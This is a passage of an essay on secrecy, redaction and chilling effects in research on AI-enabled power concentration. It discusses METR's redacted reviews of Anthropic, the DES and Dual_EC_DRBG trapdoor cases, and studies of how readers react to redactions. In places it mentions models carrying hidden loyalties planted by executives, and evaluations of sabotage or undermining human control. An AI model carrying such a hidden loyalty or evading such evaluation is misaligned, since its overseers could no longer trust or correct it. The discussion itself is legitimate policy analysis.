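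An early test came in November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This bears on entrenchment because a company that pulls far ahead of its rivals may gain the exclusive access that worries Forethought. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them.

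METR had kept the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It used that right, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Much of the missing evidence was also ambiguous, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. That makes its absence more serious, because readers can't offer a different interpretation of evidence they haven't seen. An honest summary could have replaced clear evidence fairly well.

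A committee of the British House of Commons then asked about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information, which was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. White accepted that the refusal "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and described this as a trade-off the company was still assessing. The decision-maker was therefore identifiable and gave reasons, but the company that had made the redactions also decided whether elected legislators could see the redacted material.

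OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations in November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The protocols also cover disputes and conflicts of interest. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI under agreed rules of access, and they may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency". It comes close to Thompson's idea, since readers can judge the restrictions without seeing the withheld information. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay and sets out what the group expects to publish and under what conditions.

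NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but he praises the choice of evaluators and points out that nobody had forced OpenAI to do anything. But a company that grants access voluntarily can usually withdraw it.

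Gyges (2026) makes this the main point of a harsher critique, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written before the arrangement began. Gyges argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. Anthropic has compared the evaluators to examiners who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners.

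Another difficulty with the comparison is that bank examiners can check a bank's accounts against established rules. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Cotra argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. This argument applies even more strongly to entrenchment, where methods are less settled. A trusted examiner can report whether a company has met a standard, but many people need to see the evidence before anyone can work out what the standard should be.

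### When a subject can edit the research

Suppose an evaluator finds that an AI company's chief executive could plant a hidden loyalty in a model without anyone noticing. The company would have a good reason to redact the details, since a criminal or a foreign agency could use the same weakness, but also a bad one, since the finding concerns its own chief executive. A reader couldn't tell from the redacted report why the company had removed them.

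Motives for redaction can be mixed even when nobody is hiding anything. Publishing information that would speed up Anthropic's competitors might make AI development more dangerous, and it would certainly cost Anthropic money. Paul Keim, in a comment on the botulinum case that Lewis and colleagues quote, called it unethical to impede competitors for "personal, professional, or commercial motives". But Anthropic can make the same redaction for an ethical motive, and may sincerely believe that it has.

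*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* includes a rule that companies may not remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. Such a rule helps only if someone outside the company can enforce it. One approach is to let an outsider see the original and judge each redaction. METR (2026) did this when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might carry out sabotage, assessing the redaction decisions against four criteria, including their scope. Sagar's difficulty remains, since the public must now trust METR, but an outside reviewer could at least object if the company tried to hide an embarrassing finding.

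Redactions are also easier to notice than changes in wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. The public version said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

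A reader of the public version would have come away more confident than the company was, although the two versions don't contradict each other and the difference isn't evidence of an intention to mislead. Unlike a blacked-out passage, the public sentence gave readers no sign that anything was missing and no reason to ask for the rest. The difference mattered. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

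Governments face the same conflict when officials classify an analysis of their own leader's emergency powers. The one advantage governments have over companies is that courts and legislatures may be able to overrule the leader. An entrenched leader would try to remove that check first, and secret rules about what researchers may publish would make this easier.

### The case for having gatekeepers

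Without a gatekeeper, the author decides whether a paper appears. Authors know their own work best, but they want credit for it, and they may not know what an intelligence agency has learned about who would use it. Many researchers seem willing to share the decision. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2019, 59% of them supported review before publication for work with some chance of an adverse impact, although most also favoured sharing research openly. While 84% thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% said this of the trained model. Only 17% of those contacted took part, and the questions were about machine learning rather than politics.

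Leaving the decision to authors becomes riskier as more of them have the same idea. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). If ten researchers independently discover a dangerous method, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

The most optimistic of the ten researchers effectively decides for everyone. If they instead voted, and published only if at least six were in favour, the chance of a wrong decision would be about 1 in 7,000. Real researchers share assumptions, so their mistakes would be correlated and a vote would help less. It would still generally be safer than letting the least worried researcher decide.

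The same arithmetic shows the risk of giving every member of a review board a veto. Suppose the method is harmless and each of the ten has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous. The chance that at least one of them blocks publication is again 65%. The decision then depends on the most anxious reviewer instead of the most optimistic author. Informal secrecy norms can have the same effect if a researcher who consults several colleagues feels unable to publish after one of them objects.

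Accountability also has drawbacks. Appeals take time and show the paper to more people, and written reasons can reveal part of what is being withheld. In a field of a few dozen researchers, it would also be hard to find appeals panel members who had never worked with the author. It seems reasonable to require less accountability from someone who delays a paragraph for a month than from a body that can keep a whole subject out of print for years.

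Defenders of gatekeepers also assume that authors will comply. An advisory board could hold back the H5N1 papers because two journals and two teams of scientists cooperated. A researcher who thinks the danger is exaggerated can ignore a secrecy norm and post the paper online. Such a norm most reliably restrains careful researchers, who were already less likely to publish something dangerous.

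## The suspicion that secrecy protects particular people

Careful researchers who follow a secrecy norm can look as though they have something to hide. Suppose a research group announces that it has found a way for the head of an AI company to take control of a government, and that the details are too dangerous to publish. The group may be right, but a group that wanted to spare the executive embarrassment or please a donor could make the same announcement, and outsiders would struggle to tell the two apart.

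Research on entrenchment is more easily suspected of using secrecy to protect particular people than most fields are. The people it warns about include heads of state and the leaders of AI companies, who can also employ researchers and pay for studies. 80,000 Hours lists a lack of transparency among the factors that could help a small group gain power, because people can't easily oppose actions they can't see. Researchers who show alarming papers only to one another also lack transparency, which makes them look a little like the groups their papers describe.

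Little is on record about the field's ties to such people, beyond METR's disclosure about social ties. 80,000 Hours mentions private funding but does not name the donors. None of this is evidence that anyone has withheld a finding to protect a friend or a donor, but a suspicious reader will still ask who the donors are.

### Good and bad motives for the same secret

People who keep a secret often have several motives at once. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gives an example in the 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He predicts that the leaders of a project that builds AGI, which the essay defines as an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, will hide it for some months. He expects them to fear general chaos and competitors who race harder to catch up, concerns a public-spirited person could share. Privately,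 they may also fear that somebody will shut the project down. A leader with all these fears could sincerely cite only the first two.

What outsiders should infer from silence depends on how common silence is. Suppose 10% of research groups have a selfish reason to hide an awkward analysis, and these groups withhold it 90% of the time. If the other groups also withhold such work often, say 60% of the time, the share of withheld analyses that come from selfish groups is:

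(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 14%

If the other groups withhold only 10% of the time, the share rises to 50%. The numbers are invented, but they show a trade-off. Honest researchers attract less suspicion in a field where withholding is routine, but dishonest ones are also harder to detect. An honest researcher who withholds one paper in a mostly open field may look guilty.

### Two encryption standards

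Cryptographers have faced this problem twice with standards that the NSA helped to produce. The first was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), an IBM design that became a national standard in 1977. The government published the whole method, including eight lookup tables that scramble the message, but did not explain how the designers had chosen their numbers. Many people suspected that the tables hid a "trap door" that would let someone who knew about it read the messages.

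Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, finally gave the reasons. Coppersmith had helped design the tables, and wrote that the team had known since 1974 of a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and follows the difference through the cipher. This is useful because the secret key cancels out. If *a* and *b* are the two messages, *k* is the key and ⊕ marks the bits where two strings differ, then:

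(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

If a table often turns a given input difference into a predictable output difference, it helps the attacker work out the key. The designers therefore required that, of the 32 pairs of inputs with any given difference, no more than eight could produce the same output difference, so a prediction about one table is right at most a quarter of the time. If the tables behave independently, a prediction across *n* tables is right at most (1/4)ⁿ of the time. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who found the attack independently in the late 1980s, estimated that using it on DES would take about 160 trillion chosen messages.

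The suspicion about the tables was wrong, because the secret had protected a strength. But according to Coppersmith, IBM kept quiet after discussions with the NSA because disclosure would have weakened the United States' cryptographic advantage over other countries. Meanwhile, the Japanese company NTT designed a cipher called FEAL, and outside researchers attacked versions of it in 1988 and 1990 with early forms of the same technique. NTT's engineers could reasonably have said that the secret protected Americans and put NTT at a disadvantage.

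Coppersmith had helped build the cipher and said openly that he had strong opinions about it, so his word alone would not have settled the matter. His account was convincing because other people could check it. Biham and Shamir report in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that Coppersmith told them of the team's earlier knowledge only shortly before their book went to press, 18 years after IBM's discovery. By then they had worked out for themselves how well DES resisted the attack. Critics of DES were also right about its key length, which was always public. They had said from the start that 56 bits was too short, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found a key in under three days by trying one after another.

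The second standard, Dual_EC_DRBG, was a method for generating the random numbers from which computers make encryption keys. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in 2006. It relied on two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*, and the standard did not show where they came from. Multiplying a point on such a curve by a whole number gives another point, but working out the number from the two points is too hard for any ordinary computer.

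In each round, the generator multiplies *Q* by a secret number *s* and outputs most of the result. It then multiplies *P* by *s* to get the secret number for the next round. In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed what would follow if whoever chose the points knew a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*:

*d* × (*sQ*) = *s* × (*dQ*) = *sP*

An eavesdropper who knew *d* could multiply the output by it to find the next secret number, and then predict everything the generator produced afterwards. The generator leaves 16 bits out of each output, so the eavesdropper would have to try up to 65,536 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time. Shumow and Ferguson did not say that anyone knew *d*.

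In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an NSA effort to insert weaknesses into encryption standards. The New York Times linked that effort to this standard. NIST advised people to stop using the generator and removed it from its recommendations the following year. The evidence is circumstantial because nobody has published *d*, but it was strong enough for NIST to abandon its own standard.

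Before the explanations became public, outsiders had much the same evidence about DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Each had a published method, unexplained numbers and help from a codebreaking agency. Neither always trusting nor always distrusting such numbers would have been right in both cases, because the DES tables deserved trust and the Dual_EC_DRBG numbers did not.

Shumow and Ferguson, though, could describe exactly how a trap door would work, whereas critics of the DES tables had only a general suspicion. IBM also could not explain its tables without hinting at the attack, but the designers of Dual_EC_DRBG could have derived both points from a public source, such as the digits of pi, by a procedure that anyone could repeat. This would have removed the suspicion without revealing anything useful to an enemy.

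Outsiders can ask whether a secretive research group has done everything it safely can to show good faith. The group has good reason not to publish a working plan for a coup, even to prove that the plan is dangerous. It has less excuse for hiding who pays its staff, because a would-be autocrat gains nothing from a list of donors.

### How readers react to redactions

Researchers might hope to avoid suspicion by publishing most of a paper and blacking out the rest. Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues (2016), in *Classified or Coverup*, tested how readers respond to blacked-out text. They used the crash of TWA Flight 800, which exploded after leaving New York in July 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators concluded that vapour in a fuel tank had ignited, but some people believe that a US Navy missile hit the plane and that the government covered it up.

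In a 2014 study, 2,524 Americans recruited online read a short, balanced article about the crash. One group then read three government documents that supported the official explanation. A second group read the same documents with black boxes added over blank space, so they looked redacted although no text was hidden. A third group read old recipes. Everyone then rated five statements about the crash on a six-point scale, with higher scores meaning stronger belief in a conspiracy.

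One possible objection was that readers had been given no reason for the black boxes. The researchers repeated the experiment in 2015 with 2,515 new participants and told those who saw the boxes that the government had removed details that would threaten aviation safety and national security.

| | Recipes | Full documents | Documents with black boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average belief, 2014 (no reason given) | 2.60 | 2.32 | 2.52 |
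| Average belief, 2015 (reason given) | 2.64 | 2.35 | 2.50 |
| Share leaning towards a conspiracy, 2014 | 26% | 18% | 24% |
| Share leaning towards a conspiracy, 2015 | 29% | 20% | 24% |

In both years, the text made readers more suspicious with black boxes than without them. The effect was small, about 0.15 standard deviations in 2014. Nyhan and colleagues had expected the boxes to have a larger effect on people already inclined to believe in conspiracies, but found no consistent difference. This suggests that redactions in research on entrenchment could also unsettle readers who are not especially suspicious.

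Readers of the redacted documents were no more suspicious than readers of recipes, and in 2015 they were less suspicious. Releasing a redacted paper may therefore be better than releasing nothing. But the people who read recipes didn't know that any documents existed, so the experiments can't show how suspicious they would have been if the government had announced that it was keeping all the documents secret. That situation is closer to the one a research group creates when it mentions a paper it won't share.

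The experiments also don't show how much the official reason helped. The gap between full and redacted documents was slightly smaller in 2015, but the two experiments had different participants, and neither compared black boxes with and without a reason. Nyhan and colleagues expect redactions that hide real text to have a larger effect.

A larger example is the US government's decision to withhold 28 pages of an official report on the attacks of 11 September 2001. Nyhan (2016) writes that the decision fuelled a huge controversy over claims that officials were hiding evidence of Saudi involvement, and that withholding information can create the impression of a cover-up where there is none. Sometimes, however, there is a cover-up. The researchers in the Flight 800 experiments counted added suspicion as a harm because they were confident it was false, whereas more suspicion of Dual_EC_DRBG would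 have protected people.

### Whether giving reasons helps

Research on local government is more encouraging about the value of giving reasons than the Flight 800 experiments are. De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011), in *Does transparency generate legitimacy*, asked people to react to fictional accounts of decisions about schools. People were more willing to accept how representatives had reached a decision if they could see the reasoning behind it. A careful explanation after a closed meeting raised acceptance considerably, and a fully open meeting did better only when participants saw respectful, rational argument.

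Full openness can even backfire. In another experiment by Jenny de Fine Licht, described by the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2014), 1,032 participants considered an official decision either to close a library to fund a non-profit organisation or to build pedestrian crossings instead of traffic barriers. When the process was very open, people tended to accept the library decision even if they disagreed with it, but they were more willing to protest about the roads. Explaining the road decision afterwards provoked less protest than full openness did. The proposed reason is that people dislike watching officials trade safety against money. A transcript of researchers weighing a small chance of dictatorship against the benefits of a paper might provoke the same reaction.

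Explanations can also help people who are directly affected. *Det är inte över förrän det är över* (De Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson, 2023) describes two experiments about the closure of a fictional school. In the first, 2,911 people imagined that the school was in their municipality, and in the second, 3,704 people imagined that their own children went there. The second group was harder to win over, but they responded well when officials told them about the closure directly, explained its benefits and let them influence how it happened. These steps helped whether or not officials had consulted parents beforehand.

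On this evidence, a group that withholds a paper would do well to explain why, even if it never opens its meetings. But explanations have limits. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues argue that people's willingness to accept a policy depends much more on whether they like the outcome than on the procedure behind it, so a journalist who wanted to read the paper will probably still be annoyed. Readers also can't compare the reasons for withholding a paper with what is in it, whereas parents can see that a school has closed and judge whether the reasons make sense.

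De Fine Licht's *Transparency actually* describes an experiment with 1,099 participants. People who thought a decision had been transparent were more willing to accept it, but their impressions came largely from cues, such as statements by outsiders, rather than from how transparent the process had been. Actual transparency had no direct effect on acceptance. A self-serving group with good publicity could therefore win as much acceptance as an honest one. Acceptance is only part of legitimacy, and a decision can be popular with people who would object if they knew the real reason for it.

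### Publication rules at Google DeepMind

Mixed motives also shape ordinary AI research. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and authors often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, according to the report as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing the papers on the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models.

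Some of the reported decisions are hard to explain as safety measures. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says that, according to researchers, the company held back work in which Google's own models performed worse. It also reportedly held back work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The second decision is more ambiguous, because publishing that work would seem to help Google by embarrassing a rival. The company might have wanted to avoid a public quarrel or to keep attackers from learning about the weaknesses.

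These accounts come from staff, and none concerns research on seizing power. Commercial secrecy is also legal and common, and Transformer has reported similar restrictions at OpenAI. The reports matter here because outsiders can't always tell a delay for commercial advantage from a delay for safety. Those who remember the reports will be less inclined to assume that a company holding back a paper is protecting the public.

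Staff may grow suspicious too. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs startups new data show* (2026) cites figures from Zeki, whose researchers say the tighter rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who care about research. DeepMind was adding about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, down from roughly 12. The change coincided with the new rules, but rivals were also recruiting hard, and the figures don't show how much each contributed. DeepMind did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

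### The charge of inconsistency

People who want AI companies to be open but withhold their own work risk being accused of hypocrisy. 80,000 Hours, for example, favours mandatory transparency for AI companies but steers researchers away from detailed threat modelling. A company's lawyer could point out that both sides say some information is too dangerous to share, and ask why anyone should believe only one of them.

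The best reply is that duties of openness grow with power. Citizens expect a minister to account for decisions that a private person could keep to themselves, because the minister can do more harm and has more means of avoiding blame. An AI company may control systems that could one day replace an army's soldiers, a power that a few dozen researchers with a confidential threat model don't have.

Kokotajlo's change of mind supports this reply. He used to think that openness about AGI would be bad for humanity because it would intensify the race to build it, and that the best protection against bad people seizing power was for good people to build it first. He now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that even good people will be tempted to abuse so much power. Secrecy may also fail against the people it is aimed at. Kokotajlo points out that the Manhattan Project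 was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

Under Kokotajlo's proposal, the public would know what the latest AI systems can do and could criticise the people making decisions about them, but terrorists would not get the models' weights. Once its systems passed a certain level, a company would publish their best scores and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access. It would also publish its argument that the systems are safe, and let employees criticise that argument in public without approval. Kokotajlo accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner. He expects company leaders and governments to exaggerate this drawback, and thinks that ten to a thousand times more brainpower would go into checking the safety arguments. He is not confident in the details.

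A commenter on the essay doubted that openness would spread power, because whoever sets an AI system's goals would still have it, and the US government might take over if developers went public. The commenter added that no existing method can faithfully combine the preferences of all humanity, so there would be nobody suitable to hand the power to. The objection is strongest against the hope that publicity alone will produce a fair outcome. People could still use what they learned to demand legal limits earlier, while they had some power to enforce them.

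Kokotajlo's compromise suggests that researchers should publish who makes decisions and why, and withhold only the part that would let someone cause harm. His essay also shows how little outsiders can learn from a delay. He says it sat in his drafts for a year and that he wishes he could have released it sooner, but he does not say what prevented him, and the reason may have been ordinary.

The reply about power is weaker for researchers who show withheld work to the officials who write laws, since these researchers already share in public power. A researcher employed by an AI company belongs to both sides of the comparison. The rule is also easy to abuse, because almost everyone can name somebody more powerful. A company could point to a government, and a government to a foreign rival. Researchers who rely on the rule should expect to become more open as their influence grows, although by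 then they may be used to working privately.

Calling the researchers inconsistent doesn't show whether either side should be more or less secretive. If a company's secrecy is unjustified, it remains so when its critics also keep secrets. But those critics will find it harder to persuade a legislature to reject a chief executive's unexplained claim of danger if they also ask it to accept one of their own.

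### Suspicion of published work

Publishing the research would not end suspicion of the field. Work on how a president might use a loyal automated army can read as an attack on the current president, and work on AI companies can read as a favour to their competitors. 80,000 Hours tries to prevent this by stating that its scenario about an invented company does not refer to any real actors. Kokotajlo's essay discusses the White House more directly, and the commenter who disagreed with it was especially pessimistic because of the administration then in office. A supporter of that administration might have stopped reading there.

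The proposals can also look partisan, because few of them affect everyone equally. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that stricter government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for executives to seize power but easier for officials. It also suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States, which an American official might see as a plan to weaken the country. Researchers who wanted to avoid such arguments would have a reason unrelated to danger for withholding their work.

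Readers who know only that a paper exists have to judge it by its authors' friends, employers and donors. If the paper were published, they could test it for bias by replacing the president in its examples with one from the other party, or one company with its rival, and seeing whether the argument still held. If it proposed limits on executives but none on officials, they could point that out.

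## Newcomers and critics who stay away

Someone who could spot a bias in research on entrenchment may never take up the subject because of a chilling effect, in which people avoid permitted work or speech for fear of disapproval or penalties. For example, a political scientist who has heard that papers on automated armies are dangerous may write about something else, even though writing such papers is legal.

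Secrecy can keep newcomers out of the field by three routes:

- They can't read the work, so they may repeat it or conclude that there is nothing to join.
- They can't tell what the field allows, because nobody has written the rules down.
- They fear that experienced people will judge them reckless for asking the wrong question.

The term "chilling effect" fits only unclear rules and fear of judgement, because a student who can't find the literature isn't staying away out of fear. Releasing more papers would help that student, but would do little for someone worried about a future employer's opinion.

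Critics face an extra difficulty when a researcher says the decisive reasons are secret. Suppose an economist argues that auditors would easily detect hidden loyalties in AI systems, and a researcher replies that an unpublished analysis shows otherwise. The economist can take this on trust, keep arguing against an analysis they cannot read, or drop the subject, as most people with other things to write about will.

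### Advice to people considering the field

80,000 Hours ranks AI-enabled power concentration among the most pressing problems in the world, though in about September 2025 it knew of only a few dozen people working on it. It still advises most readers to keep the risk in mind for now rather than work on it directly. It also advises people to choose other work if they doubt their own judgement or have nobody with good judgement to give them feedback.

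There are good reasons for this advice. Badly executed plans could backfire, and the guide does not yet endorse any intervention confidently enough to direct large numbers of people towards it. The field also has few jobs. A few dozen researchers would struggle to supervise several hundred beginners, and a beginner who publicised a poorly considered scenario could alarm the people whose cooperation the field needs.

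80,000 Hours also encourages some newcomers. It says the work is probably the best option for people well placed to do it, and it would like more of them to train AI systems to follow the law, audit models for hidden loyalties and design policies that distribute power. It lists published reading and links to a form for expressing interest. Forethought runs the form and passes responses to other researchers. Not everyone gets a reply, but some people may get help with funding or mentoring.

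The advice may still keep out people the field needs. A retired army officer who knows how orders travel through a headquarters but has never thought about AI could reasonably read the warning about judgement as a reason to stay out. The condition about feedback is harder for outsiders to meet. A graduate student in Oxford can probably find someone to read a draft, but an equally careful constitutional lawyer in Nairobi may not know whom to ask.

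Nobody has reported how many readers followed the advice, or what they would have contributed. Many would have stayed away even if the field had published everything, because so few jobs were available.

### Unclear rules in biosecurity

Some members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, work on preventing catastrophic pandemics, including deliberate ones. They have more experience of informal secrecy than entrenchment researchers do. An essay on the movement's online forum describes what this secrecy is like for junior people. Even senior specialists disagree about what is too hazardous to discuss, so a beginner can't learn the limits by asking one of them. The specialists also find it hard to explain why an idea is dangerous without spreading it. Staff at one large funder have much influence over how the field handles secrecy, but are too busy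 to explain their reasoning to everyone who wants to enter it.

One biosecurity researcher who commented on a draft of the essay thought junior people fixated on a few approved ideas. People kept asking whether the researcher planned to work on protective equipment or germ-killing ultraviolet light. Many other ideas would help defenders more than attackers, but even experienced colleagues seemed reluctant to explore them.

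Silence of this kind can reinforce itself, because newcomers learn what is acceptable by watching what others discuss. In a group of ten researchers, for example, one might be willing to talk openly about how a leader could abuse emergency powers without hearing anyone else do so, another only after hearing one colleague, another after hearing two, and so on up to nine. If the first researcher speaks, all ten eventually will, but if the first hesitates and keeps quiet, nobody will, even though the other nine are as willing as before.

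The essay also illustrates the critic's difficulty with the example of a permanent stockpile of powered respirators for 1% of the world's population. At an assumed price of $500 each, the respirators would cost about $40 billion, and since they last around five years, the stockpile would cost roughly $8 billion a year. To justify that expense, its supporters would have to explain which pathogens make ordinary masks inadequate, which they are reluctant to do. One professor sympathetic to the movement couldn't understand how its biosecurity specialists expected to solve a problem without being able to discuss its nature.

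This testimony comes from a few people, some of whom helped with the essay. None of them counted the people who had left or never joined. A grantmaker in the field replied that hazardous information was only one reason for the silence. Publishing also takes time, may upset prospective donors and can create public-relations problems, and the grantmaker thought these obstacles were easier to fix.

Clearer rules are possible. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024), which a course run by BlueDot Impact adapted, advises newcomers to biosecurity. It lists topics that seem safe to discuss, to reduce beginners' fear and doubt. For example, beginners can say that some companies sell synthetic DNA without screening orders properly, but shouldn't compile a list of those companies. A similar document on entrenchment might encourage newcomers to discuss any historical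 coup but discourage them from writing step-by-step plans for a coup against a particular government.

Bakerlee and Alexanian admit that caution makes it harder for new people to work out what is going on, and call its effect on the field's thinking "awful". They also suggest that when a conversation becomes hazardous, it is sometimes best to change the subject without saying why, because an explanation would draw attention to the hazard. This could add to the confusion, since a beginner might not notice that the conversation had reached a boundary, or might notice and wrongly conclude that the whole subject was forbidden.

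### Pressure on critics of existential-risk research

Critics can fear for their careers even when their work reveals nothing dangerous. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that the methods used to study existential risks, such as human extinction, were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase harm. Cremer wrote in a post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, that the paper had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of them chosen because they were likely to be sceptical.

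Many reviewers of Cremer and Kemp's paper improved its arguments. Others, often senior scholars, tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. Cremer and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. Some people privately thanked them for writing what they would not have dared to write themselves.

Cremer did not know whether the fear of funders was justified, and several grantmakers replied that it was not. One promised not to hold the paper against its authors or their institutions when making decisions. Another said that whoever had issued the warnings did not speak for Open Philanthropy, a large funder in the movement. This grantmaker saw no risk in the paper that should have made its authors consider withholding it. The philosopher Will MacAskill offered to help fund similar criticism.

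These replies are evidence that the funders were more tolerant than people assumed. But the funders could correct the rumour only because Cremer and Kemp had ignored it and published. If a critic abandons a paper because a senior colleague privately warned that funders would object, the funders may never learn about the warning.

Some of the resistance may have had other causes. One commenter thought the paper covered too much and skipped obvious counterarguments, including the case for developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. Cremer answered that no other work in the field had to address every objection. Another participant later pointed out that a much harsher public critic of the field had originally been a co-author, which might explain why some reviewers found the paper hostile. The conversations were private, so outsiders can't judge how much each of these factors mattered.

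The commenter who disliked the paper also argued that researchers who consistently produce bad work should eventually lose funding. Others replied that funders find it hard to separate poor quality from conclusions they dislike. Research on entrenchment has the same difficulty, and a colleague who fears upsetting a donor can also tell a critic that their paper is too dangerous to publish. The critic may not know enough to disagree.

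### Scientists caught in a political controversy

Testimony from people who are angry or hurt can't show how common such experiences are. For *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) surveyed everyone caught up in one dispute. In 2003, the US House of Representatives narrowly rejected a proposal to cancel five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), most of them for research on sexual behaviour. Later that year, a congressional staff member accidentally sent the NIH a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers, many of whom studied sex or drug use. The NIH reviewed the grants, defended all of them and cancelled none.

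Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers two to three years later, then sent a survey to all 162 people involved in the dispute, 82 of whom replied.

| Reported response to the controversy | Share of the 82 |
|---|---|
| Removed potentially controversial words from later grant applications | 51% |
| Dropped studies or chose not to renew them | 17% |
| Reframed studies to make them less politically sensitive | 7% |
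| Changed jobs or left academic research | 5% (four people) |

About 10% said the controversy had made them more committed to finishing and publicising their research, though even they censored themselves. All but eight of the researchers had already applied to the NIH again. Many considered the wording changes cosmetic. One researcher described studying "women at risk" instead of sex workers.

The survey doesn't prove that the controversy caused these changes. It had no comparison group and relied on memory, and the people who replied may have differed from those who didn't. Three people refused to take part because they feared someone might subpoena the data, while eight were eager to help. Everyone Kempner approached had already won a large grant, so the survey also can't show how many students saw the dispute and chose another subject.

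Because the researchers had removed the telltale terms from their applications, nobody could tell any longer from a keyword search of the NIH's database whether funding for research on sexuality had fallen. Researchers who disguised work on entrenchment as general work on AI policy would similarly make it harder to tell whether the field was shrinking.

Politicians had attacked these researchers in public, whereas a secrecy norm works mainly through colleagues. *Forbidden Knowledge* (Kempner, Merz and Bosk, 2011) provides evidence closer to that situation. In 2002 and 2003, Kempner interviewed 41 academics in six fields, from microbiology to sociology, about knowledge too taboo, sensitive or controversial to produce. Of these, 37 disagreed that a journal should reject a paper because its results clashed with society's norms. But 39% said that they or their colleagues had chosen not to pursue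 or publish something because it contradicted their discipline's accepted beliefs.

The 39% includes stories about colleagues, so it is not the share of academics who censored themselves. It also comes from 41 people who agreed to talk, out of 95 the researchers tried to reach. The interviews are more useful for showing how people learned where the limits were. People told one another about colleagues whose careers had suffered, and the constraint interviewees mentioned most often was the mere expectation of a penalty.

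One addiction researcher knew of good evidence for giving cocaine users vouchers for clean urine tests, but avoided studying the method because it was politically sensitive. When Kempner asked whether anything had happened to prompt this concern, the researcher called it "an intuitive sense". Such intuitions can be wrong. A microbiologist told Kempner that nobody in their right mind would apply for money to study the genetics of race, but by the time Kempner and colleagues published, they noted active interest in the subject.

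Newcomers to entrenchment research have few such stories to learn from, because the field is young and its best-known work is public. They may therefore copy the caution of biosecurity researchers, who deal with different hazards.

### Easier access to engineered mice

Economists have measured the effect of relaxing a restriction on research materials. In the late 1990s, NIH agreements made certain genetically engineered mice easier for academics to obtain. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) linked engineered mice to the papers that had described them, and compared later research using mice covered by the agreements with later research using other engineered mice.

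This method, called difference-in-differences, separates the effect of the agreements from growth that would have happened anyway. Suppose that papers using the covered mice rose from 10 to 18 a year, while papers using the other mice rose from 10 to 13. The estimated effect would be:

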